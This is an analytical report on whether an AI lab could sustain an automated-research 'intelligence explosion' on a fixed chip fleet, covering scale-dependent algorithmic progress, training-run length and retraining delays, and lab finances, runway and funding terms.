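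In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested which past improvements depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer, removed later improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements and the switch from the LSTM, the previous standard network, to the transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

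They then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and found that the transformer's lead grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

A second improvement also depended on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that labs should increase both in equal proportion, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. By 2023 this correction produced a gain of about 3.7 times. Together, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in doublings.

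The Kaplan rule shows how small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models tested, and also to mistakes in counting parameters and setting up the training. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge only in larger runs. A lab that relied on small experiments alone could make the same kind of mistake and discover it only after an expensive final run.

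Yet the same study contains evidence that small experiments often work. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, and the two gained from scale at almost the same rate. For changes like these, a cheap test gives about the right answer for a large model, at least over the range they tried. Even the transformer's advantage was visible in tiny models, and so was its tendency to grow. Researchers who ran a series of small tests and looked at the trend could have seen that it was promising. (Gundlach and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which design to test.)

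Their main conclusion depends on extrapolation, because 2023 budgets were far larger than the budget of any run they did. They reconstruct a total of 3,360 times, and the earlier estimate is about 6.5 times that. They did no experiments on data selection, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab, however, found that the improvements that helped large models most also took the most compute to find and validate (*how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*). If that remains true, a lab without enough compute for its experiments would still find plenty of small improvements but would miss the few that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might make small models worse but large ones better, in which case researchers who tested them only on small models would discard them.

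One consequence of scale-dependent progress is that a lab with a fixed fleet loses the gains that existing algorithms would have brought as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that holding training compute at 10^18 operations lengthens the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency since 2017 from about 7 months to about 13. That is close to the slowdown from 9 to 16 months for image recognition. The comparison uses much larger totals than the current version of the Gundlach paper, so the agreement may be partly luck.

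The lab may also find it harder to discover new algorithms of this kind. But a leading lab's frozen fleet would let it work at a very large scale, far above 10^18 operations. If someone had invented the transformer when labs already had 2023 budgets, the extrapolation implies that labs would have got the whole 352-fold gain at once. A lab with 2 GW could benefit from a similar discovery without new chips, provided its AI researchers recognised the idea in small tests and kept enough compute free to try it at full size.

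Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better training data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from a handful of scale-dependent changes. AI researchers could probably do a lot of data work, such as checking, filtering and writing new problems, without large experiments. But Ho and Whitfill think a software explosion could be less likely if data proves to be the main driver, because models of research effort usually assume that progress comes from inventing algorithms.

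### An experiment that could settle it

More analysis of past spending is unlikely to settle the value of ρ, because labs increased staff, chips and model size at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also want tests of how well algorithms developed in small runs carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to measure σ.

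A lab could use its own staff and AI agents to test whether experiments would run short of chips. It would randomly assign each research project either normal or reduced experiment compute, and either normal or greatly increased AI labour. After a few months, a separate team would retest each project's best result on a larger model and measure how much training compute the result saved.

The changes would have to be large. With α at 0.5, quadrupling labour makes research 2 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and no trial with a few dozen projects could reliably detect that difference. Cutting some projects' compute to 1% of the normal amount would be more informative, and it would free chips. The table gives the formula's predicted output for these projects as a share of a normal project's output.

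| ρ | 1% of the compute, normal labour | 1% of the compute, 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 6% | 15% |
| −0.4 | 4% | 5% |
| −1 | 2% | 2% |

The two camps differ clearly in the last column. A surge could achieve a lot on existing chips if a hundredfold increase in AI labour restored most of the lost output, but the lab would need new chips soon after the initial jump if that increase restored almost nothing.

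Today's agents still need people to rescue many of the longer tasks, so 100 times the tokens would not provide 100 times the labour, and a poor result in this test might reflect weak agents instead of scarce chips. Teams would also hear about each other's discoveries, which would make the groups look more alike than they were. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether an idea works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that much, but they do such runs anyway and could include the trial's best ideas in the next one.

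## Training successor models on the same clusters

Some software improvements, such as faster code for running models, help a lab's AI researchers immediately. But a better training method doesn't help them until the lab trains a new model with it, and training occupies chips for weeks or months.

Research continues while a new model trains, so the model is behind the lab's latest methods when it finishes. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, methods improve 1.6-fold during a three-month run. If a surge cut the doubling time to one month, they would improve eightfold.

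### How long training runs take

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who rely on a 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Emberson and Edelman. The analysis covered 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

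Developers disclose little, and good figures for the length of training runs in 2026 are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute to more chips, better chips and longer training, but gives no current run length. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 open models and groups of models, and only two entries reported development time fully enough to meet its criteria.

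*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, uses data that OpenAI published on 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. These data offer an indirect clue to how long each training run takes. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so OpenAI has trained a new model about every four months. Some runs may have overlapped, in which case each could have taken longer than that.

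The illustrative lab reserves 5% of its fleet, about 90,000 H100-equivalents, for final runs. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, as Transformer's source estimates, these chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about nine days. Lee (2025) found similarly ample capacity at a single site in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*. But a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 H100s for months, or nearly half of the lab's fleet. The lab would have to take chips from customers and experiments or find better algorithms so that a smaller run would be enough.

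### Spending an efficiency gain on speed or capability

Suppose the lab's final runs take 100 days and its AI researchers make training four times as efficient. On the same chips, the lab could now train an equally capable model in 25 days. Or it could train for the full 100 days and get a model that would previously have needed four times the compute. That would add about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues use. A 50-day run would halve the training time and add 4.5 points.

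Each time a lab halves the length of its training runs, it uses up one doubling of efficiency that could have made the model more capable. In return, the lab gets AI researchers trained with newer methods.

Very long runs are wasteful even today. Epoch AI estimates that labs should avoid runs of more than about nine months, because a lab that started later, with better algorithms and chips, would finish with a better model. A simple formula applies the same reasoning to a lab whose chips don't change. The effective compute in a model that finishes on a given date is proportional to

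L × 2^(−L/D)

where L is the length of the run and D is the doubling time of training efficiency. A longer run does more computation, but it uses older methods. The best length is about 1.44 times D, which is six and a half months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and about six weeks if it doubles every month. The table shows the effective compute for other lengths, compared with a three-month run finishing on the same date.

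| Length of run | Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | Efficiency doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 1 month | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| 9 months | 1.19 | 0.05 |

A lab in a fast surge would have good reason to shorten its training runs. Cutting them from three months to one would increase its effective compute, whereas at today's pace the same cut would reduce it by more than half.

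The formula leaves out later training stages, testing and recovery from failures, which can take up much of the schedule even when they use little compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a language model far below the frontier, whose pre-training took about 23 days and 235,000 chip-hours. A later stage called mid-training used only 12,000 chip-hours but took seven days, because the developers ran it on 64 chips instead of up to 512. More chips would presumably have shortened it. It is unknown how quickly a frontier lab could complete the whole process, including safety tests.

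### How much retraining would delay an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without blocking it. Forethought first treats each generation as two steps, improving the software and then training a model, so halving the length of the whole cycle requires halving both steps.

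Forethought's median estimate is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. The lab then needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training run. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software improvement. This assumes the lab can keep all its chips busy during a shorter run. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if it can't.

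Retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be fast, because it adds one doubling of software to the number needed to double the pace of research. If one doubling were otherwise enough, retraining would raise the requirement to two. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation implies a requirement of about 2.6 doublings, which retraining would raise to 3.6, or about 40% more.

These figures assume that labs shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also simulated a lab that automates its research suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but its first training run still takes 100 days. The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in the simulation, though in reality progress would reach some other limit first.

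| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Long training runs roughly triple the duration of an intelligence explosion, and 30-day runs roughly double it. A lab that had shortened its runs before automating research would therefore have a faster explosion than one that had not.

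Part of the delay in the simulation arises because retraining takes half of the training compute, all of which would otherwise go to research. The simulation also assumes that the lab can keep adding training to the same AI system. A lab that had to train every model from scratch could face a longer delay.

If the explosion took 16 months instead of 5, the illustrative lab's scheduled compute would double its fleet before the explosion ended, but the lab would also have to pay its bills for about three times as long.

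### Why the generation time sets a limit

In the growth equation, every software gain helps research immediately, so if r stays above 1, the equation predicts infinite progress by a definite date. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this prediction depends on ignoring the time each round of improvement takes.

Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop, in which an AI system helps to build its successor, the generation time. He writes T₁ for the first generation, T₂ for the second, and so on. Each generation adds only a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the lab completes infinitely many generations before then. The generation times must add up to a finite total:

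T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞

Capability must also eventually pass every finite level as the generations continue, which it can do even if the gains get smaller.

For example, if the first generation takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them finish within eight months. But if the nth generation takes 4/n months (4, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on), the total grows without limit even though the times shrink towards zero, and capability never becomes infinite by a fixed date.

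If generation time stops shrinking, capability stays finite on every date, even if the gains per generation keep growing. Suppose every generation takes three months and squares the capability of the last on some scale. Starting from 2, the lab reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year, which is much faster than exponential growth but still finite.

Ord considers it very unlikely that labs could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work and connects it to tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pre-training can change much more, but each round takes months.

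He thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI systems shortened the time between generations, continue at a fast exponential rate once they could shorten it no further, and eventually level off. This assumes each generation improves capability by about the same proportion.

Ord acknowledges that hardly anyone expects infinite capability, so his result doesn't rule out a large surge. If a lab cut its generation time from a year to a month and got the usual improvement from each generation, it would progress 12 times as fast. Ord warns that a steady tenfold speed-up could bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

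Ord's argument does weaken forecasts that rely on r alone. Researchers can measure r only over a limited stretch of progress, but whether growth runs away depends on the whole course of progress. A lab might have an r of 1.4 for several generations and then reach its shortest possible training time. He therefore suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, with separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

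A lab could stagger three-month training runs so that a new model arrived every month, but each model would still use methods from three months earlier. The lab would also have to divide its training chips among three runs, leaving each with a third of the compute.

### Improving one model repeatedly

A lab could avoid some of the wait by pre-training one model and then improving it many times. Past results from this approach are encouraging. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. The estimated increase was more than fivefold for most techniques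 and more than twentyfold for some.

The additional training typically used less than 1% of the original run's compute, but some techniques made the model need much more compute to run. Step-by-step reasoning improved results on many benchmarks by as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold would, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers improved results on a mathematics test by as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would, but took 200 times as much compute to run.

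If a lab's compute is fixed, a technique that needs 100 times as much compute per task leaves it with a hundredth as many AI researchers. That might be worthwhile if the technique let them solve problems that no number of weaker researchers could solve, but not if it only made them slightly more reliable.

A lab starting a surge could not simply repeat the 2023 results, because many of these techniques have since become standard and the lab would already have their benefits. The gains were also often narrow. One method of training models to follow instructions improved performance at that task as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute, but brought no improvement on many other language tests. The review drew on other researchers' experiments and could not establish the techniques' combined effect.

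Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which labs train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, the extra 8 points a year match the gain from multiplying compute by about 3.4 each year.

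OpenAI's data on its base models, meaning models after pre-training but before later training, support the same conclusion. OpenAI measured how well each one predicted text from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they were almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. OpenAI changed base models during that time, and some newer ones may have reached the same score at a lower cost. Still, it made its systems far more capable without base models that predicted that text much better.

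This kind of post-training now takes substantial compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in capability to a rapid increase in compute for reinforcement learning.

Nobody has published a test of how far a lab could improve a single base model if its compute for reinforcement learning stopped growing. The gains since 2024 came while that compute was rising fast, so gains on a fixed set of chips would probably be smaller. Chan and colleagues also find no direct evidence on how far post-training could reduce the delay caused by long training runs.

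OpenAI has not relied on post-training alone since then. Cotra and Denain report that its base models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI may have found that better base models were again worth the training time, or it may have had more chips for larger runs. Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

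Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Much AI research is easy to check. For example, an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. It is harder to check a judgment about which research direction will produce useful results in six months. Longer tasks also slow down training. If a model needs two days to attempt a research project, the lab must wait at least two days for a result to train the model on, even if it runs many attempts at once.

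## Working out how long the money lasts

A lab could run a surge without buying anything and still run out of money. It loses the revenue from chips it moves from customers to research, while its take-or-pay bills and other costs continue. The lab covers the shortfall from its savings, and its runway is the number of months those savings last.

When a lab moves chips from serving customers to research, it can give up much more revenue than the chips cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's prospectus that $2.38 billion of the compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Each dollar spent on customer compute therefore brought in almost $7 of revenue. If Anthropic had moved half of its customer compute to research,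 it would have gained at most 20% more research compute and given up about $8 billion of revenue in six months.

A lab with these finances would do better to rent more chips, even at a high price, than to take them from customers. Anthropic already rents extra chips at short notice when demand exceeds its capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this short-term compute costs significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on it was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Taking chips from customers makes financial sense only if the lab can't rent others soon enough, or if it wants to keep suppliers out of the surge.

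### What the labs earn, spend and hold

Anthropic has published far more about its finances than OpenAI has. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October. The company amended it on 2 and 10 November, adding third-quarter results and its total commitments. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*, so its figures come from leaks and press reports.

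OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July, which the Financial Times reported in September, put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the two figures may cover different things, so part of the increase may not be real.

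The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. This projected cash burn was down from about $305 billion in May. Stan explains that it could fall while planned spending rose because partners pay for much of the construction. The projection also assumes that revenue will grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

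OpenAI is projected to burn an average of about $56 billion a year, so it will have to keep raising money even without a surge. It secured commitments of up to $110 billion in February, and the total had reached $122 billion by March. In November, investors wired another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could add up to $9 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The full $20 billion would cover about four months of the projected burn. Deutscher also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year by the end of September.

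Anthropic was in a similar position a year ago. It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion and its operating loss was only about $1.3 billion. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but that figure is a poor guide to how long its money will last. About $94.3 billion of it was an accounting charge, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

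Anthropic has kept most of the money it raised. It raised $30 billion early in 2026 and more in May at a valuation of $965 billion. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves (*Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Understanding AI, 2026).

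Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Of the $81.3 billion that buyers paid, about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also planned to sell about $26 billion of non-voting shares to its business partners, including Google, Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Broadcom.

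Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and that Anthropic will incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the total Anthropic gave on 2 November excludes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts.

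Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

### How investors stage their money

A lab can't count the full announced size of a funding round as cash. *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank* (Jacobs) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay OpenAI $30 billion in three instalments. Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront, while its other $35 billion depended on a public offering or on the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the instalments were equal and the first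 ones came immediately, OpenAI received $35 billion at the start, less than a third of the total.

Forbes India reported that a significant share of Amazon's and Nvidia's contributions probably consisted of services, compute credits or cloud commitments rather than cash. Credits would help a lab run AI researchers and experiments, but they wouldn't pay salaries or bills from other suppliers.

Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments on its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report.

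The table applies these terms to a lab that keeps a surge internal and lets its revenue fall.

| Funding | When the lab gets it | Likely effect of an internal surge |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and SoftBank, $30 billion each to OpenAI | In three instalments | Little, if the dates are fixed |
| Amazon, $15 billion to OpenAI | Upfront | None |
| Amazon, a further $35 billion to OpenAI | After a public offering or AGI | Delay, unless the lab reveals the surge or lists its shares during it |
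| Broadcom, up to $42 billion to Anthropic | As lease payments fall due | Higher cost, if revenue misses the conditions |
| Part of Google's and AMD's funding for Anthropic | Linked to leases or to equipment entering service | Little, if the lab keeps taking delivery |

Amazon's condition is awkward for a lab that wants to keep a surge secret. The lab would have to publish its accounts to list its shares, when it had deliberately cut its sales. If it claimed the money by achieving AGI instead, it would have to convince Amazon, which develops its own AI models, that it had done so. A successful surge might therefore entitle the lab to $35 billion that it could not collect without telling a competitor. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so it may meet the condition through ordinary business, but a surge that delayed the listing would also delay the money.

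Broadcom's terms would make a surge more expensive without stopping it. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate adds about $1.7 billion of interest a year. Converting the notes at 85% of the market price would give Broadcom shares worth about $49 billion, or $7 billion more than it had lent, at the expense of other shareholders. The extra interest and the $7 billion are both small compared with the roughly $34 billion a year in revenue, at its third-quarter pace, that Anthropic would lose by turning away half its customers.

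Suppliers also have reasons to keep a struggling lab in business. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to about $43 billion, so it might prefer to lend Anthropic more or postpone its payments. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing of potential conflicts of interest in the loan. Such help would give the lab more time, but the lab would have to negotiate for it with an outsider.

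### The illustrative lab's runway

The illustrative lab has 2 GW in service, half of it serving customers, and another 2 GW on order. Its finances are also assumptions:

- revenue of $40 billion a year
- compute at $12 billion per gigawatt a year
- other costs of $10 billion a year
- cash of $40 billion

The revenue is between OpenAI's projection for 2026 and its pace at the end of September. The cash matches what OpenAI reportedly held in February, before it received money from that month's round. The compute price is slightly below what OpenAI seems to pay. Spending about $50 billion in 2026 on a fleet averaging 3.5 to 4 GW works out to $13–14 billion per gigawatt. The other costs are a guess.

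At first the lab makes money:

40 − (2 × 12) − 10 = 6

It has $6 billion left over each year. Now suppose it moves half of its customer compute to research, and revenue falls by half:

20 − (2 × 12) − 10 = −14

The lab loses $14 billion a year, so its $40 billion lasts about 34 months. The next table adds the scheduled compute, assuming for simplicity that all of it arrives at once and goes to research. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

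| Case | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Result | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW, customers keep their compute | 40 | 24 | 10 | +6 | No limit |
| 2 GW, half of customer compute moved | 20 | 24 | 10 | −14 | 34 months |
| 4 GW, customers keep their compute | 40 | 48 | 10 | −18 | 27 months |
| 4 GW, half of customer compute moved | 20 | 48 | 10 | −38 | 13 months |

The scheduled delivery of new chips adds $24 billion a year to the lab's bills, more than the $20 billion a year in revenue it loses by turning away half its customers. Even if the lab diverted no chips from customers, using the whole delivery for research would use up its cash in 27 months, sooner than the surge on the original 2 GW would. Commitments the lab made before the surge can therefore force it to raise money earlier than the surge itself would.

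Labs sign such contracts because they expect to sell much of the new capacity. If this lab used half of the new chips to serve customers and its revenue doubled, it would make $22 billion a year. A surge that took all of the new chips and half of the compute already serving customers would leave the lab $60 billion a year worse off than in that case.

In practice, the chips would arrive over a year. At a steady 0.5 GW a quarter, the lab's fleet averages 3 GW in the first year, and the lab loses $26 billion. The remaining $14 billion lasts a little over four more months at the full rate of loss, so the money lasts about 16 months instead of 13. Chan and colleagues calculated that research might take 17 months to become ten times as fast, not counting any delay for training new models.

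The lab would also have to start raising money long before its account was empty. If it wants to keep $10 billion in reserve and needs six months to arrange a funding round, it would have to approach investors within about three and a half months on the 13-month runway, or about 20 months on the 34-month runway. An extra $35 billion, the size of Amazon's conditional commitment to OpenAI, would extend the 13-month runway to almost 24 months.

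Halving customer compute might not halve revenue, because a lab would cut free users and its least profitable customers first and could raise prices for the rest. If revenue fell by only a quarter, the surge on 2 GW would cost $4 billion a year, which the lab could afford for a decade. But customers who get slower service might leave, and losing a few large ones could cut revenue sharply. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If revenue fell by three quarters, the cash would last 20 months on 2 GW. On 4 GW, it would last 17 months if revenue fell by a quarter and 10 months if it fell by three quarters. This range is much narrower because the compute bill affects the result more than the lost revenue does.

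Anthropic's own money would last longer. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit it could draw on. The share sales would bring the total to about $250 billion before fees. Suppose its revenue fell to half the third-quarter pace, or $34 billion a year, and its costs other than compute stayed at $16 billion a year, as in the first half of 2026. It also has $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027, so it would spend about $53 billion more than it took in during the first year. Its commitments then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and the remaining money would last about two more years.

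That makes roughly three years in total, though the estimate excludes any short-term compute, and banks might not let a company with collapsing sales draw on its credit. Without a surge, and with revenue staying at the third-quarter pace, the same calculation gives between four and five years. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its savings would outlast most of the surges in the earlier calculations, but it has committed to spend so much that it can't go long without growing revenue, even if it doesn't run a surge.

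### Labs inside profitable companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no separate runway, because their parent companies fund them from other businesses, mainly advertising. If the illustrative lab belonged to a parent that generated $100 billion of spare cash a year, a $38 billion loss would take more than a third of it. Shareholders would dislike that, but the lab would have no deadline for raising money.

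Such a lab would still give up revenue if it used its parent's chips. Google would have fewer chips to rent to cloud customers, and Meta would have fewer for selecting advertisements. The managers of those businesses would presumably object, but Google's or Meta's chief executive could overrule them without asking investors for anything.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us" (quoted in Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Many of these companies also own their data centres and design their own chips.

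Even these companies may look for outside money to expand. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. This is weak evidence that Google would need outside capital for a surge, because the money is for expansion. A company short of cash could postpone new data centres while its lab kept using its existing chips.

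xAI is a more complicated case because its parent earns rent from AI chips. SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, said Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. The amount has since grown, and Tom's Hardware puts it at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. If SpaceX took all those chips back for a surge at xAI, it would lose about $37 billion a year. It raised $85.7 billion in its own public offering in June, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, which would replace a little over two years of that rent if SpaceX had no other use for the money.

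### When better models pay for more compute

A surge could also bring in money. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI raises output, which funds more compute and data. In their framework, the strengths of separate feedback loops add up. So even if AI systems improved research too little for progress to accelerate on a fixed set of chips, it could still accelerate if the lab kept spending new revenue on more chips.

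A rough calculation suggests that the lab could keep progress speeding up without spending much of its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress speeds up if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than 15%. They estimate that better AI systems have recently contributed 9% at most. At 9%, new chips would have to contribute another 5–6%. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the lab needs about 8% more research compute for each point. The illustrative lab uses 1 GW for research, so the extra compute would cost about $1 billion a year, or 2.5% of its revenue. If better AI systems contribute only 3% per point, the cost rises to about 5% of revenue.

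Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that, rising 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its models gained about 16 points over roughly the same period, or 18% more revenue per point. Other causes, such as new products and customers learning to use the models, must explain part of the growth. Even a third of the growth would be enough if the lab could spend nearly all the new revenue on research compute.

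Better models seem to affect sales. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only about 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to competitors. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is approaching its limit, in which case further improvements would bring in less revenue.

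A lab can earn this revenue only from models it sells, and in an internal surge it doesn't release its best models. It could sell a weaker version of each new model and keep the strongest for research. It could also keep its existing revenue by serving customers more efficiently. With 4 GW, the illustrative lab's cash would last 27 months instead of 13 if it freed its 0.5 GW this way at the start.

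If investors expect future revenue, a lab can sell them shares to pay for compute before that revenue arrives. At Anthropic's offering price, 1% of the company was worth about $15 billion, more than the illustrative lab would lose in a year of surging on its existing 2 GW. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and Moran put the company's value at around $2 trillion, so the same 1% would have raised about $20 billion. Investors paid these prices after Anthropic warned in its filing that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its own progress. Nobody can tell how much of the price reflected that prospect rather than sales growth.

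A lab could not easily rely on such expectations while hiding the surge. If revenue fell by half without explanation, investors would probably value the company less. The lab could tell a few large investors in confidence, but then outsiders would know about the surge and have agreed to finance it.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that capital, electricity or the growth of the wider economy could limit how fast compute grows. At $12 billion per gigawatt, a lab that doubled its fleet four times, from 4 GW to 64 GW, would have a yearly compute bill of about $770 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's July presentation projected for five years.

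## Judging when new chips and power must be ordered

A lab that has the money for more compute still has to wait for it. It needs chips, memory, a building and electricity, which come from different companies. It can arrange them in parallel, so the total wait is closer to the longest single wait than to the sum of them all.

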